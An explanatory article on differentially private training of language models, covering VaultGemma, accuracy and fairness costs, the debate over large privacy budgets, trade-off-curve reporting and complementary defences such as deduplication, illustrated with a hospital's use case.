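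Google describes VaultGemma as comparable to non-private models from about five years earlier. That is slightly generous, since GPT-2 was six years old and scored higher on three of the six tests given to both models. GPT-2's ARC-Challenge score looks odd, though, because it is also higher than Gemma 3's. VaultGemma trails Gemma 3 most in general knowledge, where it answered fewer than a third as many questions correctly.

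To test memorization, the team gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it produced the next 50. VaultGemma never did, even when the test allowed 10% of the text to differ, while every non-private Gemma model showed some memorization. The test covers only one way of prompting, but if a passage occurs in only one training sequence, the guarantee applies however the model is prompted.

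When Google released VaultGemma, it called it the largest open model pretrained from scratch with DP. VaultGemma still seems to hold that record. In September 2026, *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) still used it as the example of private pretraining. Private fine-tuning has been done on larger models, such as the one with 8 billion weights that Zhang and colleagues used.

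### What fine-tuning loses

Ramesh and colleagues tested whether private models get facts wrong more often. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-weight language model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including some about AI products that didn't exist when GPT-J was pretrained. They had it write articles on those topics and used another model to check what percentage of its claims the real articles supported. The unit of privacy was a sequence of 512 tokens.

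| Model | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Fine-tuned without DP | 37.7 | 56.1 |

Fine-tuning at ε = 8 didn't improve results on the AI articles. The differences were small, and the one between ε = 16 and no DP on these articles wasn't statistically significant. Human raters saw a larger gap. Among the better AI articles, they found support for 54% of the non-private model's claims but only 32% of the claims made by the model at ε = 16.

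Many papers measure how much DP degrades a model by its perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better. In the same experiments, the private model often had lower perplexity than the non-private one on the science topics but still got more facts wrong. A hospital that checked only perplexity could conclude that DP had not made its model worse.

Developers can also improve accuracy without changing ε. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) does this by choosing public pretraining data to suit the private task. For a 355-million-weight model trained on mathematical text at ε = 1, a well-chosen mixture gave about 13% lower perplexity than equal amounts of each public source. This only helps if suitable public data exists, and hospital notes have few public equivalents.

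The software has become much easier to use. In June 2026, at the privacy engineering conference PEPR, Sinha and colleagues presented JAX-Privacy as proof that DP works at production scale. They showed developers how to fine-tune Gemma models privately, compared memorization before and after, and demonstrated tools for auditing the result. VaultGemma was trained with JAX-Privacy, so the claim is fair for the engineering, but it doesn't mean that the resulting model will be accurate enough for a hospital.

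### Who loses the most accuracy

In the hospital's run, one record can shift the final weights by about a quarter of the noise's standard deviation (μ ≈ 0.25). Four patients who share a rare disease can together shift them by one standard deviation, and 40 patients by ten. The model can therefore learn something from the 40, but the effect of the four is hard to distinguish from noise. No other method with the same guarantee would avoid this, because an attacker could use anything the model reliably learned from one patient to infer that the patient was in the data.

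Clipping adds to the accuracy loss for unusual patients. A model tends to fit these patients poorly, so their gradients stay long and lose the most when the program cuts them to length C. Knolle and colleagues found that underrepresented groups were also the most exposed to membership inference, so the patients who most need DP may also lose the most accuracy from it.

In 2019, Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov showed that their private model lost more accuracy on underrepresented groups, such as darker-skinned faces, than on others. Near and Darais also warn in their 2023 draft for NIST, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, that some private methods can create or magnify bias.

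Newer results are mixed. Berrada and colleagues reported in 2023 that when they fine-tuned large pretrained models on medical images with differential privacy, the performance gaps between demographic groups were no larger than in non-private models. Pretraining may have helped by teaching the models useful features before noise was added.

Pretraining can't help with facts that appear only in the private data. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, for 15 epochs. Without noise, the pretrained model learned facts that appeared once per epoch. At ε = 30 it learned only those that appeared 60 times per epoch, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none. A larger dataset might need fewer repetitions, because DP does badly on small datasets and the invented facts filled only 580 examples per epoch. But some private datasets, such as a hospital's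 records of a rare disease, are also small.

A hospital should therefore report accuracy for each group as well as the average. If it publishes those figures for its own patients, it also needs to add noise to them and include them in its privacy accounting.

### The dispute over large values of ε

Developers have accepted a wide range of ε values. VaultGemma has an ε of 2, and Feng and Tramèr cite a federated learning system with an ε above 8. For the 2020 census, the US Census Bureau announced an ε of 19.61 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ for the data used to draw electoral districts. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues write that an ε below 10 is a common rule of thumb in deep learning, in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (2025).

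People who accept such values point out that known attacks do poorly against models trained with them. Kulynych and colleagues cite experiments in which an ε above 10 still prevented practical reconstruction of training records, and McKenna and colleagues mention the same for values above 1,000. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* adds that DP-SGD protects against someone who holds the weights, although users of a deployed chatbot see only its answers. On this view, developers give up accuracy to defend against an attacker with more access than those users have.

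Critics reply that the bound itself guarantees almost nothing. In an example from the blog *Ted is writing things*, an attacker starts out 10% sure of a guess about someone, and at ε = 7 the output can make them more than 99% sure. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) argues that large budgets don't fit the theory, and that companies may use the label "differential privacy" to suggest protection that those budgets don't guarantee.

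The experiments are good evidence against reconstruction, but much weaker evidence that easily guessed facts, such as a patient's HIV status, are safe. Attacks also improve, and malicious weights can already bring leakage much closer to the bound than ordinary audits suggest. Hiding the weights is not enough to prevent leakage, since Feng and Tramèr's attack needs only the model's raw scores. A hospital that relies on a gap between the bound and known attacks may be making a reasonable bet, but it should tell patients that it is taking that risk.

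The critics also go too far in places. An ε of 1 seems clear enough, since it means that a 50% suspicion can rise to at most 73%, but *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* doubts whether any ε other than 0 has a clear interpretation.

### From ε to the risk of an attack

Part of the dispute comes from judging a training run by a single (ε, δ) pair. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an image model trained for 2,000 steps with noise multiplier σ = 9.4 and sampling rate q = 0.33. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the trade-off curve limits an attack's detection rate to 61%, while the limit calculated from ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ alone is 99.95%.

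Kulynych and colleagues extend the curve to other attacks. Suppose an attacker could guess a patient's diagnosis, or reconstruct a record, with probability b without the model. If the training has trade-off curve f, then with the model

probability of success ≤ 1 − f(b)

The same formula covers singling out a person in the data, guessing an attribute and reconstructing a record. It assumes an attacker who knows every other record. The image model in the example has a nearly Gaussian curve with μ of about 1.57, and its ε is about 7.5 at δ = 10⁻⁵. That gives these limits:

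| Chance of success without the model | Limit from the curve | Limit from ε and δ alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.6% | 18% |
| 1% | 23% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 61% | 99.95% |
| 50% | 94% | 99.97% |

So both sides are partly right about this model. It protects a rare diagnosis far better than you would expect from its ε, but an attacker who starts out 50% sure could still end up nearly certain.

A hospital can also work backwards from an acceptable risk. Suppose it wants no attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% to detect more than 1% of members. Using the pair alone, it would need ε = 2.3 at δ = 10⁻⁵, which for a Gaussian curve means a μ of 0.57. The curve itself allows

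μ = Φ⁻¹(0.999) − Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 0.76

which corresponds to an ε of about 3.2. The hospital can meet the same target with about a quarter less noise. Kulynych and colleagues report savings of about 20%, and in one test, where GPT-2 classified the sentiment of texts, this raised accuracy from 52% to 70%. Most tasks will probably gain less, but the gain costs no privacy by the measure the hospital chose.

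Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026) reassess the census ε of 19.61 in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*. For a given false-positive rate, they calculate the ε that, with δ = 0, would limit detection to the same level as the Bureau's original guarantee. This ε is 4.25 at a false-positive rate of 1%, 2.94 at 5% and 3.18 at 10%. These values are much less alarming than 19.61, but an ε of 4.25 allows a detection rate of up to 70% at a false-positive rate of 1%, so the worst case is still concerning.

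### What developers should report

Gomez and colleagues want developers to report μ because it describes DP-SGD almost perfectly in one number. They also show that values of ε at different δ are not comparable. A run with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ can be more private in every respect than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Terada and colleagues object that μ isn't on the familiar scale of ε and can fit other kinds of noise badly, so they prefer their equivalent ε, stated with its false-positive rate. For DP-SGD the choice matters little, since anyone can calculate one from the other when the curve is Gaussian, but it would be a mistake to leave out the curve altogether.

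NIST finished its official guidelines (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) in March 2025. NIST explains that a lack of standards makes it hard to assess vendors' claims, such as a promise that nobody can ever re-identify a person in a database. In their draft, Near and Darais warn against comparing guarantees with different units of privacy, even if ε and δ are the same, and advise developers to use existing libraries instead of writing their own. They present the draft as a first step towards standards that would allow certification.

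Experts interviewed for *We Need a Standard* (2025) want a privacy label to list the unit of privacy, the algorithm and its settings, who adds the noise, how useful the result is, and how well actual attacks worked, as well as ε and δ. A hospital could fit this on one page, and patients' representatives could then question the choice of ε before training starts.

### Cheaper defences

Deduplication, which removes repeated text from the training data, requires little more than a search through the dataset and adds no noise. Noor and colleagues found that models reproduce repeated details far more often, so deduplication can help a lot. Changes to ordinary training can also help. The VaultGemma report found that newer non-private Gemma models memorized less than older ones. But neither approach limits what a better attack could recover from a text that appears once.

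Output filters are also cheap, because the developer doesn't have to retrain the model, but they have the weaknesses that the book-extraction experiments exposed.

These methods work well alongside DP. Removing copies before training makes a per-record guarantee cover more of what a patient would consider one secret. Filtering out names and phone numbers protects people whose details appear in many records, who get only weak protection from a per-record guarantee. Google trained VaultGemma with DP and also filtered some personal information out of its training data.

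If a small clinic fine-tunes a model with an ε low enough to give meaningful protection, the result may be no better than the pretrained model it downloaded. The clinic could then pool data with other clinics or use the pretrained model without fine-tuning. Deduplication, filters and strict access control will lower the risk of leakage if it fine-tunes without DP, but they won't give its patients a formal bound on that leakage.
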